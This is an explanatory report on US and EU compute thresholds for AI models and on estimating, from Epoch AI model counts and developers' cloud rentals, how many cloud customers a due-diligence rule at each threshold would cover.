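# Estimating how many cloud customers exceed compute thresholds for due diligence

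## Compute thresholds and what can be counted against them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Governments in the European Union and the United States have used such thresholds since 2023 to single out the largest AI models. Some proposals would also use them to decide which customers a cloud provider should examine more closely. The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A large model takes so many of these steps that totals are given in powers of ten. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

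### Renting compute and checking the renter

To train an AI model, a developer feeds data through it on many specialised chips at once, often for weeks, in what is called a training run. Some developers own their chips, but many rent them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS). The customer opens an account, chooses how many chips to rent and for how long, and pays by the hour or under a longer contract, while the chips stay in the provider's data centre. Some customers never deal with the provider because they buy from a reseller, which holds one large account and sells portions of its capacity.

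A provider's billing records show accounts, chips, hours and payments, but not FLOP. Unless it asks the customer, the provider may not know whether a month of chip time went to training one large model, training fifty small ones, or answering questions from the customer's own users.

Cloud providers can run a basic check on customers or carry out enhanced due diligence. The basic check establishes who the customer is. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, sets out a detailed version. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of that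 customer or exercised substantial control over it. In enhanced due diligence, the provider also asks what the computing is for, what models the customer trains and whether it passes the capacity on to others, and then keeps monitoring the account. This takes staff time, so it is reserved for customers above some level of use.

The threshold chosen determines how many customers the provider has to examine, because training runs differ enormously in size. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, reported at least 324 known models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP and only a few above 10^26.

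### The candidate levels and their legal status

The lowest candidate threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute above that amount as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and therefore subject to the EU AI Act's duties for such models. The October 2023 US executive order on AI used the same number, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The next candidate, 10^25 FLOP, comes from the AI Act, which uses it to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes.

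The 2023 order also set a general threshold of 10^26 operations for training large models, and a hardware threshold for clusters, which are sets of machines joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports from US persons who planned a training run above 10^26 operations or came into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report, all of them model developers or hardware owners. A company that only rented chips would have reported if its own training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not otherwise.

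President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that define covered models by computing power, and the California and New York laws use the same threshold as the revoked order, 10^26. The federal executive order of mid-2026 instead defines "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarks, according to the same newsletter.

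All of these levels apply to a model, a run or a cluster, but one clause of the 2023 order concerned cloud customers (Federal Register, 2023). It directed Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set the technical conditions for such a model, the order treated a model as qualifying if it both required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

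The cloud proposal of January 2024 was meant to turn this clause into a working rule, but it did not set a compute level. BIS wrote that it would determine the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed, and that they might include pre-training compute above some amount. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the order behind the interim level was no longer in force, so the only federal FLOP level written for cloud customers never took effect through a final rule.

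Export controls also set a threshold for some cloud customers in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop companies from renting, in third countries, the chips that they may not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main provision. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The threshold may change, because comments are open until 19 January 2027 and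 Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

This changed policy as well as introducing a new number. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The 12 million figure, however, is a threshold for needing a licence, not for enhanced due diligence. The customer check comes earlier and applies below that figure. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any of them has a restricted-country owner. If the data centre will not supply this information, that raises a red flag the exporter has to resolve. A provider cannot tell whether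 it has passed 12 million units for restricted companies until it knows which of its customers are restricted companies. Checking the name on the account is not enough, because the licence requirement also covers remote access used to train or supply models for those companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

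The other U.S. measures of 2026 are mostly based on who the customer is or what it appears to be doing. A January draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, regardless of how much compute they use. It would also require Commerce to report to Congress each year the percentage of cloud customers that are "specified foreign entities", a rare official statistic on who rents cloud computing. In June, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* announced a bill, apparently the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. A chip export rule in the Federal Register allows certain sales to China only if the receiving firm has "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures.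 The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January but still needed Senate approval; Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) told companies to expect enhanced due diligence if it became law.

Up to December 2026, none of these measures sets a compute threshold at which a provider must look more closely at its customers in general. Any estimate of how many customers such a rule would reach has to use a threshold from another source.

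| Level | Origin | What has to exceed it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | A general-purpose model | In use |
| 10^23 operations | 2023 US executive order | A model trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A model presumed to pose systemic risk | In force |
| 10^26 operations | 2023 US executive order | A model or training run, including a foreign cloud customer's | Revoked |
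| 10^26 operations | California and New York laws | A frontier model | Enacted |
| 10^20 operations per second | 2023 US executive order | A computing cluster | Revoked |
| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | US export rule of November 2026 | Computing provided to restricted-country companies | In force, open for comment |

### The levels in chip-hours, dollars and chips

Since a provider sells chip time, a level in FLOP means little to it until someone converts the figure. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (that is, when each number takes up 16 binary digits). Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. An assumption of 40 percent utilisation is reasonable for a well-run job, and gives

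990 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

Dividing 10^25 by this figure gives about 7 million chip-hours, and the other levels scale by factors of ten. The table below also shows how many H100s would reach each level in 90 days of continuous running. The two rental costs use illustrative rates of $2 and $4 per chip-hour. Actual prices vary with contract length and market conditions, so a reader with a current price can multiply it by the chip-hours.

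| Level | H100 chip-hours | H100s running for 90 days | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 32 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3,200 | $14 million | $28 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 32,000 | $140 million | $280 million |

A due diligence rule set at 10^23 would deal with a quite different population of customers from one set at 10^26. At the lowest threshold, the customer could be a university group or a small start-up with a modest grant, while at the highest it is a firm that can spend $100 million or more on a single run.

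The conversion from FLOP to chip-hours is rough. At 30 percent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 9.4 million chip-hours, and at 50 percent it takes 5.6 million. Training at 8-bit precision doubles the H100's maximum speed and could halve the hours, as would a newer chip with twice the throughput. If a provider converted a FLOP level into chip-hours once and never revised the figure, the same number of hours would cover more and more training over time. But these errors are about a factor of two, while the candidate levels span a factor of a thousand.

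The cluster figure refers to the theoretical maximum, so it needs no utilisation rate. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so reaching 10^20 takes about 101,000 of them, or half as many at 8-bit. The 2023 order did not specify a precision. The reporting proposal of September 2024 settled two smaller points: a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations, and the maximum excludes sparsity, a technique of skipping zeros that lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds.

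The order's stand-in for cloud customers has two conditions, one on total operations and one on cluster capacity, and they are badly matched. A customer with 32,000 H100s could finish a 10^26-operation run in 90 days, but those chips have a combined maximum of only about 3 × 10^19 operations per second. Unless they were part of a larger cluster, the run would have met the first condition and failed the second. A cluster just large enough to meet the second condition would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. The stand-in would therefore have covered fast runs and missed slower ones of the same size, so a count of models above 10^26 operations would have overstated the number of customers the stand-in covered.

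The November 2026 figure, 12 million TPP, is far smaller. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so an H100 has a TPP of about 990 × 16, or 15,840, and the threshold corresponds to some 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running all year at 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would perform just under 10^25 FLOP and cost about $13 million to rent at the lower of the two rates above. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The new export rule's threshold is therefore close to the EU's 10^25 and well below the old American figure when measured by what a customer could train in a year.

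How many customers exceed the threshold depends on whether it applies to each company separately or to all of them combined, which the lawyers' summaries leave unclear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as more than 12 million TPP provided to "a" restricted-country company, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" in the plural. Suppose a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese firms. Each firm has about 4.8 million TPP, so no licence is necessary if the firms are counted separately. If they are counted together, the total is 14.3 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold.

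### Five things to count

Every estimate of this kind has the same ambiguity. There are at least five things to count against a threshold, and most published numbers are counts of something other than customers.

Public lists record models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by further training V3, and it does so to avoid listing many variants that are hard to track. Both BIS proposals of 2024 define a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so further training of an existing model is a separate run. A developer is the firm or laboratory responsible for the runs. A cloud account is the unit that a provider opens, bills and can inspect. One developer may hold several accounts, and a reseller's single account may serve many developers.

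The last unit is the regulated provider, the company that must do the checking. Under the January 2024 proposal, this meant any US person offering IaaS products, including US resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. BIS read "IaaS products" broadly enough to include content delivery networks and proxy services, which speed up or relay internet traffic. Many regulated providers would never host a large training run, so their number is almost no guide to the number of large customers.

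A hypothetical developer, Tern, illustrates how much the counts can differ. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training. Tern has two accounts at provider P and one at provider Q. In its first account at P, it trains model A with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then refines it with another 4 × 10^24. It uses the second account at P to serve its users and trains nothing there. In its account at Q, it trains model B with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and abandons a further run after 7 × 10^24.

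| Unit | Tern's total | Above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 4 | 0 |
| Models released | 2 | 1 (model A, with its refinement added in) |
| Developers | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud accounts | 3 | 2 |
| Providers | 2 | 2 (each hosts an account above the level) |

A rule about single runs would not cover Tern, although the firm has used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A public list of models would show one entry above the threshold, but would omit the abandoned run and the account at Q where it took place. Each provider sees only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and only Tern knows the total. Both providers would have to open a review, so the same developer would be reviewed twice.

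Providers also would not see FLOP directly. If P used billing records to flag every account above 7 million chip-hours, and Tern's service for its users consumed 8 million, P would flag that account too, raising the count to three accounts. The count also depends on the period over which a provider adds up use. If Tern's two runs at Q fall in different years, the annual total for that account never reaches 10^25 FLOP.

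## How many AI models exceed each compute level

Models are the easiest of the five units to count, because developers usually announce them. Almost every published figure comes from Epoch AI's database, which held 3,731 models in late November 2026, according to *Records*, the guide to the database's fields. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also gives totals for several thresholds, but it uses Epoch AI's data, so the two sets of numbers are not independent.

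### Finding the models

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* limits entry to models that have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have actually been trained. The documentation requirement matters most for due diligence, because a firm can rent a great deal of computing without publishing anything.

Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe in *Tracking large-scale AI models* how they searched for the models in Epoch AI's count of those above 10^23 FLOP. They started with leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks), because models with more training compute tend to score higher. They looked up the top model on Papers With Code for every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results. They also checked every model there with at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On Hugging Face, a repository of downloadable models, they searched for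 models of that size with more than 100 downloads. They then ran keyword searches in 15 languages other than English and read the first 100 results for each term. The Chinese searches found many large models they hadn't known about. Searches of the scholarly literature added no models that the other methods had missed.

To list models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven developers with enough hardware for such training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked for lesser-known developers mainly through test scores. A language model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to exceed that level (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). Image and video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI judged them by users' preferences and the developer's resources.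 This search can miss a large training run that produced a poor model, even though the customer would have rented as much computing power as for a successful run.

Many published counts cover only "notable" models. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion. These criteria, current as of June 2026, are stricter than those Kumar and Manning listed in April 2025, when 1,000 citations or a cost of $1 million was enough. It is unclear when the criteria changed, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for it and the database's main page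 still gave the figure of 1,000 citations in July 2026.

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Few developers publish a FLOP total, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. Its preferred method, described in *Estimation*, is to count operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or part of a word), training a language model takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. The alternative is to start from chip-hours, as in the earlier conversion.

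Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, for Epoch AI to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a maximum speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation this gives

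312 × 10^12 × 1,720,320 × 3,600 × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The results differ by about 9 percent, which is negligible when the candidate thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart. A cloud provider could apply only the chip-hour method to its billing records, and the method works only if the provider knows which hours belong to which model. Meta used 3.3 million chip-hours on the whole Llama 2 family. A provider that had rented out those chips and assumed they trained a single model would have estimated about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the correct figure.

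Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from what the training cost. Epoch AI used the known cost of training Mistral Large and the hourly price at Scaleway, a cloud provider, to estimate that the run took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, so Epoch AI could only give a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

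When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the developer's model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI withheld the known compute figures one at a time and tried to estimate them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

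Errors close to 10^25 FLOP matter most for a count at that level, and in the published examples they were overestimates. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A member of the Llama 3 family used 6.3 × 10^24 and was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. The method would have wrongly placed both models above the threshold, and it placed no model below the threshold that was actually above it. These are only two cases, but there is a reason to expect more overestimates. Developers get better performance from the same amount of compute each year, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used by newer ones. Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also avoids the method for "reasoning" models, which use extra compute when they answer.

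About 95 percent of the records have a confidence label, which Epoch AI defines as a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a 90 percent interval of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Counts from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the main counts by date. The figures for the end of 2023 are the observed totals that Kumar and Manning used to check their forecasting model, and they exclude DeepMind's AlphaGo game-playing systems as outliers. A dash means the row's source gives no exact total for that level, although Rahman and colleagues chart the spring 2024 counts at several other levels.

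| Date | Above 10^23 | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 0 | Notable, with a compute estimate |
| Spring 2024 | 81, and 86 more possible | – | – | – | All known |
| End of 2024 | – | – | 24 | 0 | All known |
| April 2025 | – | – | About 30 | 2 | All known |
| May 2025 | At least 324 | – | – | – | All known |
| November 2026 | 521, including possible cases | – | 33, none newer than about May 2025 | 2, with the same limit | All known |

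The figures of 81, 324 and 521 models at 10^23 FLOP were not all counted the same way. The 521 includes models that Epoch AI marks as possibly above the level, as well as those it marks as above it. The equivalent figure for spring 2024 is 167, the sum of the 81 confirmed and 86 unconfirmed models in Rahman and colleagues' count. On that basis, the number tripled in about two and a half years. Some of the increase probably comes from better searching, because Epoch AI was still automating its searches of foreign-language news at the time of the earlier count.

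The latest count of models above 10^25 is out of date. Epoch AI still showed 33 in November 2026, but the newest of them, such as Claude Opus 4 and the video model Veo 3, came out around May 2025, so the count reflects the middle of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that developers released roughly two such models a month during 2024. If they only kept to that pace, they would have added about 35 more by the end of 2026, and the true total would be around twice the published one.

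The count of 33 also depends heavily on judgement. Epoch AI rates its evidence as high-precision for nine of the models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. Nine of the 25 models with a figure are below 2 × 10^25, close enough to the threshold for a modest error to matter. The developer of Inflection-2.5, for example, reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still assumed at least 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently exclude them. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55.

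Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. The current list also has two, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the April count cannot have included it. The model that dropped out was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI now puts at 6.4 × 10^25. The true total is almost certainly higher than two by now. For example, the list omits Grok 4, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as pretrained on more data than any earlier model.

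### Cases that make the count too low or too high

Epoch AI counts a base model and its further-trained version as one model, as it does for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. This makes the count too low if the further training exceeds the threshold, but further training usually uses much less compute than the original run. Suppose a start-up takes Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and trains it further with 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's training compute figures include the base model, so the new version's total would be just above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The start-up's cloud provider would have sold it only 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the lowest candidate threshold. Counting every variant at its full total would therefore greatly overstate the number of large customers. The database names a base model for 709 of its entries, so the effect could be large.

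The list of models above 10^25 FLOP may include some double counting. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have separate entries, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, all three entries share one large pretraining run.

Models that come in several sizes cause the opposite error. Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute and includes the others only if they are notable in their own right. Meta also released a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the Llama 2 family includes at least two runs above 10^23. A list with only the largest version of each model would undercount the runs. This matters less at 10^25, because the smaller versions usually fall below the threshold.

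Unreleased models make every count too low, by an unknown amount. Rahman and colleagues point out that some laboratories may keep large models secret, and that companies selling security software or services to other businesses often disclose no technical details about their products. Experiments also use compute without producing a model that anyone could list. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big AI companies put a lot of their total compute into experiments to find which training methods work best. A provider would see the chip-hours for these models and experiments on the customer's account.

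The list of 33 models includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI describes as still in training. The list therefore overstates the number of available models by one, but the entry is appropriate for due diligence because an unfinished training run also uses chips.

Reporting delays make recent totals too low. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but others can take months. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their forecasting model because that year's smaller models were still visibly missing in April 2025. Another delay comes earlier, between the training run and the announcement. A customer might use thousands of chips all spring for a model that it announces in the autumn. The provider would have to carry out its checks in the spring, before any public list could include the model.

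The largest gap in the data at the highest compute levels is closed models from 2026. Epoch AI notes that developers of the most advanced models publish fewer training details than they once did. The list of models above 10^25 includes none from 2026. Omitting these models makes the count too low, but adding them based on their benchmark scores could make it too high, because those scores tend to overstate the compute of newer models. Compute figures are also missing across the database as a whole, which gives training compute for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38 percent).

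Most of these errors lower the count, and the ones that raise it are small by comparison. Correcting for double counting might remove a handful of models from the 33, while including the eighteen months missing from the list could add several dozen.

### Coverage below the frontier

Epoch AI's coverage is most complete for the largest models and becomes less complete as the threshold falls. Of the at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, Epoch AI counted 156 as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Using 84 as the count of models above 10^23 would have missed about three-quarters of those Epoch AI already knew about.

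The same gap appears in the 2023 data alone. Rahman and colleagues found 42 models above 10^23 released that year, while the total in Kumar and Manning's notable set rose by only 25, from 29 at the end of 2022 to 54 at the end of 2023. Both groups used Epoch AI's data, so the difference is probably mostly because Kumar and Manning counted only notable models with a compute estimate.

Cost is the main reason the filter affects small models most. At the rental rates used earlier, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs far less than $1 million, so the model can qualify only through citations, users, performance or historical importance. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2 70B, with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, cost $1.1 million, just enough to pass the old cost test. If cost is proportional to compute, the new threshold of 1 percent of the cost of Grok-3 corresponds to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the old level.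 Notable-model totals from after the change would therefore include fewer models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP than the old tests would have admitted.

Coverage also varies by type of model. Language models made up 69 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed. Image, video and robotics models were more common among the 86 whose compute they could not confirm, partly because companies that sell such systems rarely describe their data or hardware. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably worse than its coverage of language and vision. The low threshold in the 2023 executive order applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a search built around language benchmarks would find few of these.

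Downloadable models may also be over-represented at the lower levels, because a search of public repositories finds them easily. In spring 2024, 38 of the 81 confirmed models were downloadable, and 86 percent of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A company that trains a model with as much compute for its own use, such as a bank detecting fraud, has no reason to publish it or enter it on a leaderboard.

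This makes the published counts much less useful for a due diligence threshold of 10^23 than for one of 10^26. Few companies can pay for a run of 10^26 without attracting attention, so the main problem at that level is keeping the list up to date. Much smaller customers can afford a run of 10^23, including firms outside the AI industry. A regulator could take 324 as the minimum number of models above 10^23 in May 2025, but could not set a maximum from the lists.

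The gap widens if the rule adds up all of a customer's training over a year. A research group that ran 100 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each would reach the 10^23 threshold, although each model used only 1% of that amount. The group's provider would have to review it, but a count of models above 10^23 FLOP would not include it.

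## From AI models to the firms that rent the compute

Turning a count of models into a count of cloud customers takes four steps of arithmetic. Start with the number of models above the level and divide it by the average number of models per developer. Subtract the developers that train only on their own hardware. Then add the customers that pass the level without a model on the list. This gives

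C = M / k − O + A,

where M is the number of models, k the models per developer, O the developers that rent nothing on this scale, and A the additional customers. Finally, multiply C by the average number of providers each customer uses. The result is the number of firm-provider pairs, which is closer to the number of reviews because every provider has to check the customer for itself.

At 10^25 FLOP there is enough public evidence to attempt every step except A, for which there are only examples.

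### Twelve developers behind 33 models

The 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 came from 12 developers, so k, the average number of models per developer, is 2.75. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models, while four developers have one each. New models from the same few firms raise k without adding developers. The roughly 35 models probably missing from the list by late 2026 may therefore add few developers.

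The 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out could add developers to the list. They include two video models, Seedance from ByteDance, which is already on the list, and Kling from Kuaishou, which is not. Dividing 22 by 2.75 models per developer suggests eight more developers, and the true figure could be higher if models near the threshold tend to come from firms that have trained only one.

The list also includes developers that no longer train models at this scale. Inflection, for example, still counts because of two models that Epoch AI compares with the original GPT-4.

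At 10^23 FLOP the same calculation is much harder. Companies alone developed 71 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed in 2024. Universities developed two, government institutions developed two, and companies and universities jointly developed the other six. The tally includes every organisation involved in a joint model, although perhaps only one of them rented the chips.

### Owners, renters and mixed cases

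Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The clearest cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cloud partners own virtually all of their computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

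Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also mostly rents its compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange to show that the company owns some equipment but appears to rely mainly on outside services for training and research.

Google, at the other extreme, probably owns more AI computing power than any other firm, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind had access to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips with the same total computing power as 1.6 million H100s). A due diligence rule for cloud customers would not cover any of this, because a laboratory that uses its parent's chips is not an outside customer.

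xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, mostly uses SpaceX's own chips, but it trained Grok-2, one of its two models on the list, on 20,000 H100s in partnership with Oracle. At 40 percent utilisation those chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. Oracle therefore had a large customer in 2024, the same year that xAI opened its own data centre.

Meta owned all or nearly all of its chips until late 2025. It then signed cloud contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Nebius, and reportedly one with Oracle, though Epoch AI thinks little of this capacity was running by the end of the year. Google, itself a cloud provider, has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

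It is harder to tell whether the other six developers rent or own their compute. Nvidia and Huawei make AI chips, so they presumably own what they need, although either could also rent. Epoch AI used a cloud price in its estimate for Mistral Large, but that does not establish where Mistral trained the model. Epoch AI also considers ByteDance one of seven developers with access to enough hardware, but this does not show that ByteDance owns the hardware, since OpenAI is also one of the seven and owns almost none. It is equally unclear whether Inflection and Saudi Aramco rent or own.

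| Developer | Models on the list | Hardware | Named cloud providers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | Rents | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon |
| Google | 6 | Owns, with a rental from October 2026 | SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 5 | Rents | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, SpaceX |
| Meta | 2 | Owns, with rentals signed from late 2025 | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| xAI | 2 | Owns most, rents some | Oracle |
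| Z.ai | 2 | Mostly rents | – |
| Inflection, Mistral | 2 each | Unclear | – |
| Aramco, ByteDance | 1 each | Unclear | – |
| Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each | Assumed to own | – |

For 2025, excluding Google, Meta, Huawei and Nvidia leaves eight possible renters. There is evidence of large rentals for four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and xAI), so the range is four to eight. By late 2026, Meta and Google also rent. With no new models on the list, this raises the range to six to ten if xAI still rents from Oracle, as Epoch AI thinks likely.

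The number of customer-provider pairs grew faster than the number of firms renting compute. In 2025 OpenAI had three main providers, Anthropic two and xAI one. Counting one for Z.ai gives seven pairs among the four documented renters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added Google and Amazon. Anthropic's two new providers, Meta's four and Google's one bring the total for late 2026 to 16 pairs among six firms. If the four developers whose rental status is unclear also rent from one provider each, the total is 20.

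These are mostly contracts, and some may not yet have delivered much capacity. Once they do, they are large enough that they will almost certainly exceed the threshold. Meta's deal with Nebius is the smallest with a published value and duration, at $3 billion over five years. That is about $600 million a year, more than forty times the $14 million that 10^25 FLOP costs at $2 per chip-hour.

Of the named providers, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google each have three of these firms as customers, Amazon and SpaceX each have two, and Microsoft and Nebius each have one. A provider that reviewed only customers with a listed model above 10^25 FLOP would have very few reviews to do.

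### Final runs, experiments and serving

The calculation so far has used single training runs because model lists record those. A rule based on a customer's total compute use would work differently, since final training runs are a small part of the compute large developers rent.

The best evidence concerns OpenAI in 2024, when it rented essentially all of its compute. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on research. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and total research and development spending, including training, at $5 billion. The final runs that directly produced released models accounted for 9.6 percent of that $5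 billion, or about $480 million, which is about 7 percent of everything OpenAI spent on cloud computing that year.

The estimate is less precise than its decimal place implies. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, research and development would come to $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8 percent. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, each at $1.50 to $3 an hour. These ranges give a total between $130 million, using every low value, and $1.2 billion, using every high value.

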